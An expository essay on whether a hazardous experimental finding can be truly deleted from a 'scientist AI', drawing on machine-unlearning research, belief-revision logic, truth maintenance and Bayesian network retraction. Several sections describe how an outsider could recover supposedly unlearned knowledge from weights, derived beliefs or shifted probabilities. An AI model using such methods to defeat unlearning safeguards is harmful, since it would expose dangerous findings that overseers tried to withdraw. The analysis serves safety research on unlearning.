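# How one dangerous finding spreads through an AI's linked beliefs, and whether deleting it works

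## What it means to delete a dangerous finding from a scientist AI

A scientist AI is a system that builds an account of how the world works from data and uses it to predict the results of experiments nobody has run yet. Suppose a laboratory uses one to help run an experiment, and the result could help someone cause serious harm. The laboratory adds the result to the system's data, notices the danger a week later and deletes the entry. Can the system still predict what the experiment showed?

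A finding stored in a database is gone once it has been deleted from the database and its backups. Most modern AI systems, however, are neural networks, which keep what they have learned in their weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the network turns inputs into outputs. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the data better. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually much shorter and on narrower data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can cleanly locate one training example in the weights and remove it. A developer can remove the example from the dataset and train a new model, which is expensive, or try to alter the existing model so that it no longer holds the chosen knowledge, which researchers call unlearning.

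In an abstract example, a dangerous finding, E, supports a mechanism, H, that would explain it but that nobody observes directly. If H is real, two untested predictions, A and B, become more likely. The system gave H, A and B modest probabilities before the experiment and raised all three afterwards, by amounts that depend on how strongly E favours H. The laboratory later deleted the entry for E, which did not mention H, A or B.

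### The Scientist AI proposal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called the Scientist AI as a safer alternative to AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals by acting in the world. The Scientist AI explains data and answers questions, and its designers want it to have no goals.

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model, the part that represents how things work, generates causal theories that could explain the data and gives each theory a weight. That weight is the theory's posterior probability: the probability a reasoner should hold after taking its evidence into account. For a theory $T$ and data $D$,

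$$P(T \mid D) \propto P(D \mid T)\,P(T).$$

The first factor favours theories that made the data likely. The second, the prior, favours short theories, so a theory that takes ten more bits to write down starts out 1,024 times less probable. Adding the new result E to the data shifts weight towards theories that contain H. This also makes A and B more probable, even if nobody enters any data about them directly.

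The other part, the inference machine, is a neural network that takes a question and a possible answer and returns the answer's probability, averaged over the theories according to their weights. Computing that average exactly would take far too long, so the designers want to train the network to approximate it, largely on synthetic examples that the world model generates. This is called amortised inference. The system does the slow reasoning once, during training, and then answers quickly using the approximation it has learned. Bengio and colleagues compare this with Go, whose rules fit on a page but which takes a large network to play well. This matters for deletion because the inference machine can absorb E without ever training on the record of E, since its practice examples come from theories that E has already reweighted.

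*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) rearranges these parts and defines them formally. The data now consist of contextualised statements, each of which is either a factual observation (a direct measurement, the output of a computation, or a proven statement) or a communication act, which records only that a named source made some claim at some time. A logged measurement of E is a factual observation, and an email in which a researcher mentions E is a communication act. A network called the Predictor learns to approximate the posterior $P_n(\cdot) = P_0(\cdot \mid D_n)$, where $P_0$ is the prior and $D_n$ the dataset of $n$ records. Another model, the Explainer, learns to propose unobserved statements relevant to a query, such as "H is real", and so comes to store past reasoning about what explains what. The Predictor estimates the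 probability of each proposed statement.

A deployment layer then controls what leaves the system. It estimates how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of some specified harm, compared with staying silent. If the increase is above a set threshold, the user receives only the word "noprediction". This layer could stop the system from telling a user about E, but it would not change the probability that the Predictor gives to E, and it needs that knowledge to work. Bogen and colleagues similarly observe that a copyright filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to be able to recognise Spiderman.

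The design does not make deletion a routine step either. Each training run uses a fixed dataset, and later observations go into a larger dataset for a later run. Removing E means training again on a smaller dataset. Bengio and colleagues place misuse of an honest Predictor outside the scope of their safety argument, but Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues write in *The Scientist AI*, a plain-language account of the project, that LawZero, the organisation developing the system, expects to need restrictions on access. They describe the work as "currently underway", and the 2026 paper sets out what the contextualising step must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. So no finished Scientist AI exists on which to test a deletion. Most of the relevant experiments use ordinary language models, which learn to predict text and have no separate world model that an experimenter could inspect.

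### Where the finding can lodge

A scientist AI is meant to use one result to revise many beliefs. Bengio and colleagues argue that factual statements constrain one another, so that "fixing one propagates consistency pressure across the entire dataset". They count this as a strength because one underlying fact can then account for what many separate sources report. It also means the laboratory has at least five places to search for traces of a dangerous finding it wants to delete.

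- The record, with its copies. A stray email matters more than it might seem, because the 2026 design requires the Explainer to put "E is true" among its proposed statements whenever a query involves a source's claim that E. One leftover report keeps the system estimating whether E holds.
- Linked beliefs, whose probabilities should change when the system learns the finding. Here these are H, A and B.
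- New hypotheses that the system generated only because E needed explaining. Some may exist as saved text. Bogen and colleagues discuss a parallel in privacy law: if a system has inferred something about a person's health and stored it, that inference is a new data point and may need a deletion of its own.
- Learned shortcuts in the weights of the inference machine, the Predictor or the Explainer. Bengio and colleagues do not rule out that the Predictor's hidden layers contain deductions that never surface in its answers.
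- Later experiments and texts. In the research cycle of the 2025 design, the current theories determine which experiment would be most informative, people run it, and the outcome joins the dataset. If E made H worth testing, the dataset may now hold a follow-up result that has its own record and never mentions E.

### Three ways back to a deleted finding

An outsider might still extract E after the laboratory has deleted the record and altered the model. That alone would not show whether anything went wrong or what it was.

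The outsider may have found a residual trace, which is information about the finding left in the weights after an attempt to delete it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) formally describes how this can happen. It divides a language model into a backbone, which turns the input into internal representations, and a decoder, which turns those into words. Making the decoder insensitive to a piece of knowledge can reduce the amount visible in the output to almost zero. But the amount left in the representations depends only on the backbone, and in this analysis it stays above zero however the decoder is changed.

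Or the outsider may have worked backwards from derived beliefs, which the system holds, or holds more strongly, only because it learned the finding. The system declines to discuss E but remains oddly confident about H, A and B, and E is the obvious justification for that confidence. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, describe a similar problem, which they call derived capabilities. In their example, a developer trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and later has to make the model unlearn it. The model stops answering the original problems, but if it still solves new problems that it could not have solved without the disputed data, those data still influence it.

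The remaining possibility is that the system has independent support for the finding, meaning evidence it would hold even if nobody had run the experiment. Bogen and colleagues imagine a developer who removes a person's records and then retrains a model from scratch. A user supplies a few public details about that person, and the model combines them with patterns from similar people to infer a sensitive fact about the person's health without using the removed records.

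Copies and paraphrases of a laboratory report do not count as independent support. They exist only because the experiment took place, so they belong with the record. Yoon and colleagues, however, group them with independently sourced references when explaining why a retrained model may still answer.

Strictly speaking, only beliefs derived from the finding count as spread. A residual trace is part of the original knowledge that deletion missed, and independent support did not come from the experiment. Recovering a "deleted" fact therefore shows spread only if the experimenter has ruled out both.

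### Three tests of deletion

One test compares the system with a never-saw model, a model trained in the same way but without the finding. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for deletion that meets this standard. Let $D$ be the training data and $F$ the part to forget. If $\Theta'$ stands for the weights after deletion and $\Theta_{D \setminus F}$ for the weights after training on everything except $F$, exact unlearning requires

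$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_{D \setminus F}),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is a probability distribution, since training involves chance and two runs on the same data give different weights. Approximate unlearning asks only that the distance between the two distributions stay below some tolerance $\tau$. The distance can compare weights or it can compare behaviour, and a good deal turns on that choice.

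The test depends on the choice of $F$. If $F$ contains only the record of E, the comparison model still trains on the follow-up experiment and every memo about it, so it learns E's consequences. To test whether a finding has spread, $F$ has to include everything that exists only because of the experiment, and the questions have to cover H, A and B as well as E. Silence on E is poor evidence of deletion, because a never-saw model will sometimes guess E correctly. Yoon and colleagues also observe that a blanket refusal can score perfectly on measures of forgetting while behaving nothing like the retrained model.

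Retraining a large model just for comparison is often too expensive. Yoon and colleagues accept substitutes, including the strongest copy of the model saved before $F$ entered the data. A scientist AI that retrains from scratch as its dataset grows would already have such copies if its operators kept them.

A different test requires that the system be unable to deduce the finding from what it still knows. Yoon and colleagues illustrate the difficulty by asking whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Anyone who knows that the tower is in Paris can then deduce the forgotten fact. In the running example, the laboratory would have to deal with H, A and B as well as E, and decide how long a chain of reasoning to guard against.

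The relearning test can detect knowledge that questioning misses. The experimenter trains the altered model briefly and measures how fast the removed knowledge returns. If the deletion worked, it should return no faster than a never-saw model would acquire it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) devised a version in which they fine-tuned models on some of the supposedly removed facts, then tested them on other removed facts that could not be guessed from the first group. For knowledge from the models' original training, this recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. The fine-tuning data did not contain the second group of facts, so that information must have survived in the weights. A single finding like E has no second group to test, so the comparison with a never-saw model is more important.

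A system can pass a test of its behaviour and still fail a test of its weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and an identical "never-saw" model on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the never-saw model's outputs on text in both languages until the two agreed almost perfectly, so by a test of behaviour the Korean was gone. But when they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean at about the same speed as the never-saw model. The two copying models differed in their starting weights, so the first one's head start must have come from what its weights still held. Korean made up half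 of that model's original training text, so we can't infer much about a single finding from the size of the effect. The experiment does show that matching behaviour is not enough, because if the distributions of weights had matched as well, the relearning speeds would have matched too.

Retraining from scratch can produce the opposite result. Suppose the laboratory removes E, the follow-up experiment and every document that mentions either, and trains a new model on the rest. The new model is a never-saw model, so it behaves like one and relearns E no faster. But if older published results together point to H, and H implies E, a capable model can still deduce E. Yoon and colleagues regard this as correct behaviour, because a properly unlearned model should be able to give any answer the permitted data contain. They treat stopping it from doing so as a question of policy. That standard is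 reasonable when the purpose is to honour a request to delete someone's data. A hazardous finding, however, is just as dangerous when the model deduces it, so the laboratory would also have to block the answer or remove some of the older science.

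## What logic and probability say about withdrawing one piece of evidence

Deleting the record of E achieves little if the rest of what the system knows still implies E. Logicians have studied this problem since the 1980s under the name belief revision, which covers how a reasoner should change its beliefs when one is added or removed. The dominant framework comes from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, and is called AGM after their initials. AGM treats belief as all or nothing, so it suits cases where some statements strictly imply another. E only makes H more likely, so withdrawing it requires probability theory.

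### Belief sets and belief bases

In AGM, a reasoner's beliefs form a belief set, K, which contains every sentence that follows logically from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) calls this clearly unrealistic but useful, and cites the philosopher Isaac Levi's interpretation of K as what the reasoner is committed to believing, even if they have never thought of it. Contraction removes a sentence p from K. The result, written K÷p, must be a part of K that does not imply p, and contraction should remove no more of K than necessary.

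There are usually several ways to withdraw a belief. For example, someone who believes both p and q but has to stop believing "p and q" could drop either p or q. The AGM method finds every subset of the person's beliefs that is as large as possible without implying the withdrawn belief, selects the best of these subsets, and keeps only the beliefs they all share. Gärdenfors proposed selecting by "epistemic entrenchment", which ranks beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry, so a person would normally give up a single observation before a law of nature.

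A belief set does not record where a belief came from. Anyone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* is also committed to "Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*", and the set contains both sentences without marking the second as derived from the first. A belief base is a shorter list of only the beliefs a reasoner holds independently of any others. Everything else is derived from that list, and a derived belief is dropped automatically when the base no longer supports it.

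In the encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob starts from the belief about the party and the belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. Both then learn that the party will not support the subsidy. Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. Their belief sets were identical beforehand, so nobody could have predicted this difference from those sets alone.

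If a scientist AI holds H only because its base contains E and a rule leading from E to H, deleting E also removes H. If the system has also saved H as a separate entry, H remains. Questioning the system before the deletion would not reveal which case applies.

### Why a contracted belief can come back

The most disputed AGM rule for contraction is the recovery postulate:

$$K \subseteq (K \div p) + p$$

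Here "+ p" means adding p and everything that then follows. A reasoner who removes p and immediately puts it back should regain every original belief. This requirement seems right for someone who stops believing there is a dollar in their pocket and then finds it there, but it gives bad results in other cases.

Suppose a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then hears that the book is a novel and gives up the belief that she had any child. If a reliable source later reports that she did have a child, recovery requires the reader to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter. Similarly, suppose someone believes that George is a mass murderer, and therefore a criminal, and then gives up the belief that he is a criminal. If they later learn that George is a shoplifter, recovery requires them to believe again that he is a mass murderer.

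Fermé (1998) explains in *On the Logic of Theory Change* where the unwanted beliefs come from. For every belief y that disappears along with p, the contracted set still contains "if p then y". The original set contained this conditional simply because it contained y, and AGM contraction never removes it. In the Cleopatra case, the reader still believes "if she had a child, she had a son and a daughter".

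A deletion that worked this way would be easy to undo. Let V be a vague version of the finding, such as "the experiment found some effect". Contracting by V also removes E, because E implies V, but it leaves "if V then E" in place. An outsider could then recover the exact finding by telling the system only that there was some effect.

Glaister (2000) defends recovery in *Recovery Recovered*, arguing that the counterexamples misidentify what the reasoner is giving up, since people who name one belief to discard often mean to discard more. A review of the paper suggests that they may mean the belief and everything that depends on it. In *Recovery and epistemic residue*, a reply to two earlier defences, Hansson (1999) accepts the postulate as a by-product of a simplified formal model but not as a requirement on perfectly rational reasoners. Hansson expects contraction to leave some remnants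 of rejected beliefs, or "epistemic residues", but sees no reason why these should always be enough to restore everything.

For the laboratory, this dispute is about what to ask the system to delete. Deleting only E would leave the conditionals in place. To remove them too, the laboratory could ask the system to delete E and everything it believes only because of E, but the system can comply only if it can identify those beliefs.

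Belief bases provide some of that information, and recovery fails for them. Suppose a base contains "the coin was tossed" and "the coin landed heads". Removing the first entry also removes the second, because the coin could not have landed heads without being tossed. Adding the first entry back does not restore the second, because the base never contained "if the coin was tossed, it landed heads" as a separate entry. *Improving Recovery for Belief Bases*, by Johnson and Shapiro, looks for ways to bring back more of what a base loses. That makes sense for a database whose owner may have removed something by mistake, but the laboratory wants less to come back.

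Getting the same behaviour from a full belief set is harder. Fermé's solution is to contract by p and, separately, by a conditional "if p then y", then keep only the beliefs that survive both. Another proposal, severe withdrawal, also avoids recovery, but the encyclopedia calls one of its consequences highly implausible: for any two beliefs that are not logical truths, there is at least one whose removal also removes the other. A scholar who believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* would have to drop the Shakespeare belief on giving up the car belief, or vice versa. The encyclopedia still lists finding a plausible contraction without recovery for belief sets as an open problem.

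### Breaking every route to the finding

Kernel contraction shows how much must be removed from a belief base to give up a belief p. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) traces the method to work by Hansson in 1994. A p-kernel is a minimal set of beliefs that implies p, so if any member is removed, the rest no longer imply it. To give up p, the reasoner must remove at least one belief from every p-kernel, and an incision function chooses which beliefs to remove.

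Suppose the laboratory tested a sample with two assays. Let E be "the first assay was positive" and G "the second assay was positive". The laboratory's files contain four relevant statements:

- the result itself, E;
- a summary stating that both assays were positive, "E and G";
- a memo stating that at least one was positive, "E or G";
- a methods note stating that the two assays always agree, "E if and only if G".

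E has three kernels: the result alone, the summary alone, and the memo together with the methods note. The laboratory deletes the result and the summary, the only files that explicitly report the first assay as positive. But E still follows from the memo and the methods note, which look harmless when read separately. Together they state that at least one assay was positive and that the two always agree, so both were positive.

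Deleting either the memo or the methods note would break the last kernel, and logic alone gives no reason to prefer one over the other. The laboratory has a reason to delete the memo, which exists only because of the experiment, while the methods note may rest on years of unrelated work. If the memo were instead an older published result, breaking this kernel would mean deleting legitimate science either way. Entrenchment would protect the more general statement, but a laboratory worried about harm might prefer to delete the statement whose removal blocks the most deductions. In experiments on deep unlearning, researchers apply a similar idea to language models by looking for a small set of facts whose removal blocks every known deduction.

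Finding all the kernels is the hard part, because the laboratory has to know what implies what. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) points out that even in simple propositional logic, working this out takes time exponential in the size of the sentences in the worst case, and that in moderately expressive languages no procedure can settle every case. A laboratory with a large archive could therefore break every kernel it knew of and still miss one.

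### Storing the reasons along with the beliefs

The search for kernels would be easier if the system had recorded its reasons as it went along. Truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle developed at MIT in the 1970s, keep such a record. *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) gives the basic rule that when a belief changes, the system must reassess every belief that depends on it.

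In the version that Doyle (1978) describes in *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance*, each belief is a node, and each way of arriving at a belief is a separate justification attached to its node. A node is "in" if at least one of its justifications holds and "out" if none does. In the running example, E would be a premise, E would justify H, and H would justify A and B. (This treats the support as all or nothing for now.)

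Shapiro (1998), in *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems*, describes how to delete an assumption. The system marks it "out", then follows the links forward and marks "out" each conclusion that has no other justification. Deleting E therefore takes out H, then A and B. If an older experiment also supports A, then A stays in. A laboratory that only wanted to undo the spread of E would want independent support treated this way.

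Removing a conclusion takes more work than removing a premise. The system traces the conclusion back to its assumptions, deletes one of them, and repeats until no justification is left. A later design, the assumption-based truth maintenance system, labels every conclusion with the sets of assumptions that support it. To remove a conclusion, it must drop at least one assumption from each set. This closely resembles kernel contraction, except that the system has already listed the sets.

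Doyle had to guard against beliefs that support each other in a circle. Suppose a system knows that x + y = 4 and derives y = 3 from x = 1. The original reason for x = 1 then disappears, but another source supplies y = 3, and the system derives x = 1 from that. If that source also disappears, x = 1 and y = 3 each still have a justification that cites the other. A system that checked justifications one at a time would keep both forever. Doyle's system requires every belief to have a non-circular chain of reasons leading back to its premises. A scientist AI would need the same protection, because it might use H to predict A and then count its confidence in A as support for H, so the two beliefs could continue to support each other after E was gone.

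A system that has properly withdrawn E marks it "out", meaning that it has no reason to believe E, which is different from believing that the experiment failed. Withdrawal can also bring beliefs back, because Doyle's justifications can depend on the absence of a belief. Suppose the system assumed that a simpler mechanism, S, was at work as long as it had no reason to believe H. Learning E removed S by supporting H, so deleting E should restore S. A comparison with a model that never saw the finding should therefore include the beliefs that the finding removed as well as those it created.

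Gärdenfors objected that it is "intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs" and that people seldom have to withdraw a justification. Doyle replied in 1992 that updating usually takes little computation when reasons depend only on the presence of other beliefs. In the worst case, the time grows with the cube of the number of beliefs involved. When reasons depend on the absence of a belief, the worst-case time is exponential. But Doyle argues that an entrenchment ordering rich enough to replace the reasons would take at least as much computation to update. Gärdenfors's point that withdrawals are rare also carries little weight for a laboratory handling hazardous findings, which would record justifications so that it could withdraw them.

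A reasoner has to store information about which beliefs depend on which others. In Gärdenfors's example, Oscar wears a hat when it rains. A reasoner who stops believing that it is raining should also stop believing that Oscar is wearing a hat if rain was his only reason for wearing it. A truth maintenance system stores this dependence directly, while AGM represents it only implicitly, in the entrenchment ordering. *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* proves that the two general approaches are mathematically equivalent. Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, argue that a proper account needs the arguments behind the beliefs as well as the beliefs and their logical relations.

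Truth maintenance has a limit that matters a great deal for neural networks. Doyle notes that his form of contraction works only for beliefs that the system explicitly represents as nodes, because it removes the reasons recorded for them.

### The running example in numbers

Most scientific evidence changes how likely its consequences are without proving them, so withdrawing it shifts their probabilities instead of removing them entirely. Suppose the system starts by giving H a probability of 0.1. E has a probability of 0.9 if H is real and 0.1 if it is not. The same two probabilities for A are 0.8 and 0.1, and for B they are 0.7 and 0.2. Once it is settled whether H is real, E, A and B are independent of one another, so learning E changes the probabilities of A and B only by changing the probability of H.

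Learning E gives

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.5.$$

If h stands for the current probability of H, then

$$P(A) = 0.8h + 0.1(1-h) = 0.1 + 0.7h,$$

$$P(B) = 0.7h + 0.2(1-h) = 0.2 + 0.5h.$$

As h rises from 0.1 to 0.5, A rises from 0.17 to 0.45 and B from 0.25 to 0.45.

Now the laboratory erases E but leaves A at 0.45. A reader who knows the link between H and A can solve 0.45 = 0.1 + 0.7h and get h = 0.5. If the reader also knows that H started at 0.1, they can work out how strong the missing evidence was. The odds on H went from 9 to 1 against to even. The Bayes factor, which is the probability of the evidence if H is real divided by its probability if H is not, must therefore have been

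$$\frac{0.5/0.5}{0.1/0.9} = 9.$$

B gives the same answer, since 0.45 = 0.2 + 0.5h also yields h = 0.5. Both A and B have moved by the amounts expected from a change in H, which suggests that the evidence was about H. If A were at 0.45 and B were still at its original 0.25, the likely explanation would be evidence about A alone. Resetting A to 0.17 achieves nothing while B remains at 0.45, because h = 0.5 can still be worked out from B.

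Approximate answers are enough. If the system's stated probability for A could be off by 0.05 either way, h lies between about 0.43 and 0.57, and the Bayes factor between about 7 and 12. That is still clear evidence that the system learned something in favour of H. Knowing the starting probability of H matters more than precision. Without it, a reader who finds that the system now gives H a probability of 0.5 cannot tell whether it saw an experiment or always gave H that probability. An older copy of the model would show the starting probability.

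The reader can recover the strength of the evidence from the numbers, but not the materials, the procedure or the measurements. An experiment whose result had probabilities of 0.45 and 0.05 would have the same Bayes factor of 9 and leave the same traces, as would two independent experiments with Bayes factors of 3 each.

How much protection this gives depends on what makes the finding dangerous. If the harm comes from a procedure that only the record described, a raised probability for H reveals little of it. If the danger is in knowing that H is probably real, the raised probability already reveals that. Someone who can name the original experiment can also ask the system to predict its outcome. With H left at 0.5, the system gives E a probability of 0.5, compared with 0.18 if H were at 0.1.

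### A follow-up experiment that depended on the finding

Suppose the laboratory ran another experiment, F, because of E, and its result has a Bayes factor of 4 in favour of H. Suppose also that F is independent of E given whether H is real. Bayes factors of independent results multiply, so E and F together raise the odds on H from 1/9 to 4, a probability of 0.8. With F alone, the odds are 4/9 and the probability is about 0.31. The last column of the table shows how likely the system would consider the result E if someone ran the original experiment again.

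| Evidence the system uses | H | A | B | E in a fresh run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| E | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| F | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| E and F | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

Whether to delete F as well depends on the purpose of the deletion. F measured something real, and its result is equally good evidence about H whatever the reason for running the experiment, so discarding it makes the system less accurate. A truth maintenance system would normally keep F as a premise in its own right. But if the purpose is to match a never-saw model, F should be deleted, because nobody would have run the experiment without E. Keeping F leaves H at three times its original probability.

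0.31 is also too low if the system knows why the laboratory ran F. If the laboratory runs F only after seeing E, then the existence of a result for F implies E, and the probability of H returns to 0.8. The inference is weaker if the laboratory sometimes runs F without seeing E. Suppose it always runs F after seeing E and runs it one time in ten otherwise. The probability that it runs F is then 0.91 if H is real and 0.19 if not, which gives a Bayes factor of about 4.8 before anyone looks at the result. Combining this factor with the result puts the probability of H at 0.68.

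To keep F safely, the laboratory would have to remove every sign of why it ran the experiment, which might include the proposal, the date and the choice of sample. Even then, H would stay at 0.31. If the laboratory wants to return the system to its state before a hazardous finding, it must remove F. If it only wants to stop relying on E, perhaps because the instrument was faulty, it should keep F.

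### Dividing the evidence back out

Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis predicted the evidence, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Withdrawing the evidence reverses the multiplication. If D is the evidence that remains,

$$P(H \mid D) \propto \frac{P(H \mid D, E)}{P(E \mid H, D)},$$

and the same calculation applies to "not H" before rescaling.

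With E as the only evidence, the division gives 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for H and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for "not H". Rescaling returns H to its starting probability of 0.1. If the system also has F, the figures are 0.8/0.9 and 0.2/0.1, and H returns to 0.31. The system can then recalculate A and B from their links to H, without a record of their values before the experiment.

The rule is exact only if the system still has the likelihoods, 0.9 and 0.1, so it has to keep some information about the evidence to remove its effects. The likelihoods must also take the remaining evidence into account. In this example F makes no difference to how well H predicts E, but if both experiments had used the same faulty instrument, dividing by the original figures would give the wrong answer.

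The system must also have counted E only once. Suppose it treated a paraphrase of the laboratory report as a second independent result. The Bayes factors would multiply to 81 and raise the probability of H to 0.9. Dividing out one copy would lower it only to 0.5, the same as after seeing E once. The rule also leaves the list of hypotheses unchanged. If somebody thought of H only because E needed explaining, the calculation returns H to 0.1, but a system that never saw E might not have considered H at all.

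Withdrawing E can also fail when a probability reaches 0. If E were impossible unless H was true, learning E would raise H to 1 and lower "not H" to 0. Withdrawing E would then mean dividing 0 by 0. Any starting probability above 0 would have led to the same result, so the original can't be recovered from the final number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general problem that once a proposition has a probability of 1, Bayes' rule can never lower it. One proposed repair sets full beliefs infinitesimally below 1, so the alternatives keep a nonzero probability. A simpler solution is to keep a record of the original probabilities.

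### Networks that keep their original tables

Researchers solved this problem in the 1990s for Bayesian networks, which represent a set of variables and the probabilistic links between them. To calculate efficiently, a program groups the variables into overlapping clusters and gives each cluster a table of joint probabilities. When someone enters a finding, the program passes messages between clusters about the variables they share.

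*Cautious Propagation in Bayesian Networks* (Jensen, 1995) starts from HUGIN, the fastest method then available, which multiplies each incoming message into the receiving cluster's table. In the running example, one cluster contains H and A, and the first row below shows its initial table. The message from E is a pair of likelihoods, 0.9 for H and 0.1 for "not H". Multiplying them into the table and rescaling gives the second row.

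| Table for H and A | H and A | H, not A | A, not H | neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before E | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| After E | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The new table has replaced the old one, but the program can divide the message out again as long as the new table contains no zeros. If E had ruled out "not H", the last two entries would be 0, and the program could not restore their old values. Jensen shows that, for some questions about part of the evidence, the damaged tables still give upper and lower limits on the answer, but only limits.

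In 1992 A. P. Dawid proposed storing each finding separately instead of writing it into a table, and called the result fast retraction. Jensen observes that this worked only in special cases, because Dawid combined it with HUGIN, which still overwrote the tables as messages spread. Cautious propagation leaves the original tables unchanged. It stores each finding and message next to the table it applies to, and multiplies them only when someone asks a question. In the example, the table for H and A stays at 0.08, 0.02, 0.09 and 0.81, with the pair 0.9 and 0.1 stored beside it. To compute the system's beliefs without E, the program leaves that pair out. Zeros no longer matter, because nothing has overwritten the original numbers.

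Cautious propagation needs at most about twice the memory of HUGIN. Jensen counts about 21n basic operations for a network with n clusters, compared with 13n for HUGIN, assuming that each cluster away from the edge of the network has six neighbours. He concludes that the method will very seldom take more than twice as long. It gives immediate access to the network's probabilities without any single finding, and without many groups of findings, though not every possible group. For the other groups, the program can start again from the original tables and enter only the remaining findings, which is slower but equally exact.

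Jensen wanted to explain a system's conclusions, not to delete anything. One proposed measure compares the probability of a hypothesis with and without a piece of evidence. The evidence counts as important if leaving it out lowers the probability by more than a chosen proportion. When the system has both E and F, leaving out E lowers the probability of H from 0.8 to 0.31, a fall of over 60%. A laboratory could use the same calculation to find which records contribute most to a dangerous prediction before deciding what to delete.

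Leaving a finding out of a calculation does not delete it. The pair 0.9 and 0.1 would still be stored beside the table for H and A, and anyone who read it would learn that the system had seen evidence with a Bayes factor of 9. In a larger network, one message may combine several findings, so permanent deletion means erasing the stored finding and recalculating every message that included it.

A system built this way can in principle reverse the spread of a finding, because it stores the evidence separately from the links between beliefs. The laboratory can remove E, recompute H, A and B from what remains, and get the same probabilities as a system that never received E. The laboratory would also need a record of which experiments and hypotheses existed only because of E, which a truth maintenance system could provide. A neural network that has learned to output the final probabilities directly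 keeps no separate message to remove.

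## What cached reasoning keeps after the evidence is gone

In amortised inference, a system works through many related questions and reuses some of that work to answer the next one faster, often without returning to the evidence. It gains this speed by giving up the separation between evidence and conclusions that makes exact withdrawal possible.

### Stored answers, habits and retrained weights

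A memoryless system computes every answer from scratch. To find the probability of A in the running example, it uses the data to calculate that H has a probability of 0.5, then combines this with the links from H to A to get 0.45. If someone then asks about B, it calculates H again. *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014) describes a simple way to avoid this repetition, called caching. The system saves the 0.5 and uses it in both calculations. If the laboratory deletes E between the two questions, the memoryless system gives B its original probability of 0.25. The caching system still gives 0.45, because nothing has prompted it to recalculate H.

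A stored answer of this kind is easy to remove. The operators can empty the cache, or label each saved answer with the version of the dataset behind it and discard the outdated ones. They must also discard any answers computed from other saved answers. In the 2026 Scientist AI design, Bengio and colleagues specify that the Predictor keeps no writable memory between queries, so it cannot contain such a cache, but the software around it could.

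Neural networks amortise less visibly. Training looks for a single set of weights $\theta$ that brings $Q_\theta(h \mid d)$, the probability the network gives to hypothesis $h$ after seeing data $d$, close to the true posterior across many different questions. Dasgupta (2019), in *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, finds that this can blur together answers to similar questions and pass a mistake in an early answer into later answers that reuse it. Deleting a finding causes a similar problem, because later answers can reuse an early answer that depended on the finding and was correct when the system computed it.

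Some networks learn which hypotheses to consider, and this habit can also remain after the evidence is deleted. While E is in the data, H helps to explain many results, so the network learns to suggest H often. The habit doesn't assign H a probability or contain an entry that mentions E, and emptying a cache doesn't affect it. To remove it, the laboratory would have to retrain the network on the kinds of explanations that a system without E would have found useful.

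The hardest case is a system that trains on its own explanations. It answers a question about A, writes "A is likely because H is probably real", and adds that sentence to its next round of training examples. The retrained model favours H even if E is no longer in the data, and its explanations go into the following round. A search for explanations that mention E would miss this sentence. The laboratory would need a log of which model version wrote each example and what data that version was trained on. It could then return to the last copy of the model from before E and repeat the later training without the affected examples.

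### How people reuse their own conclusions

The psychologists Gershman and Goodman tested whether people cache inferences. They showed 146 people a small hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. The general at the top defected with probability 0.5. Every other officer defected with probability 0.7 if their superior defected and 0.3 if their superior stayed loyal. Participants saw what some officers had done and estimated whether another had defected. Half answered a simple question before a harder one that contained it, and the other half answered the harder one first.

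When the simple question came first, people's answers to it correlated with their answers to the harder one at 0.28. In the other group the correlation was −0.11, not significantly different from zero. In a second experiment, Gershman and Goodman recruited 134 people and analysed the response times of 103. Those who had already answered the simple question were faster on the harder one, relative to a comparison question that gave them nothing to reuse. The correlation is modest, but both results are what caching predicts.

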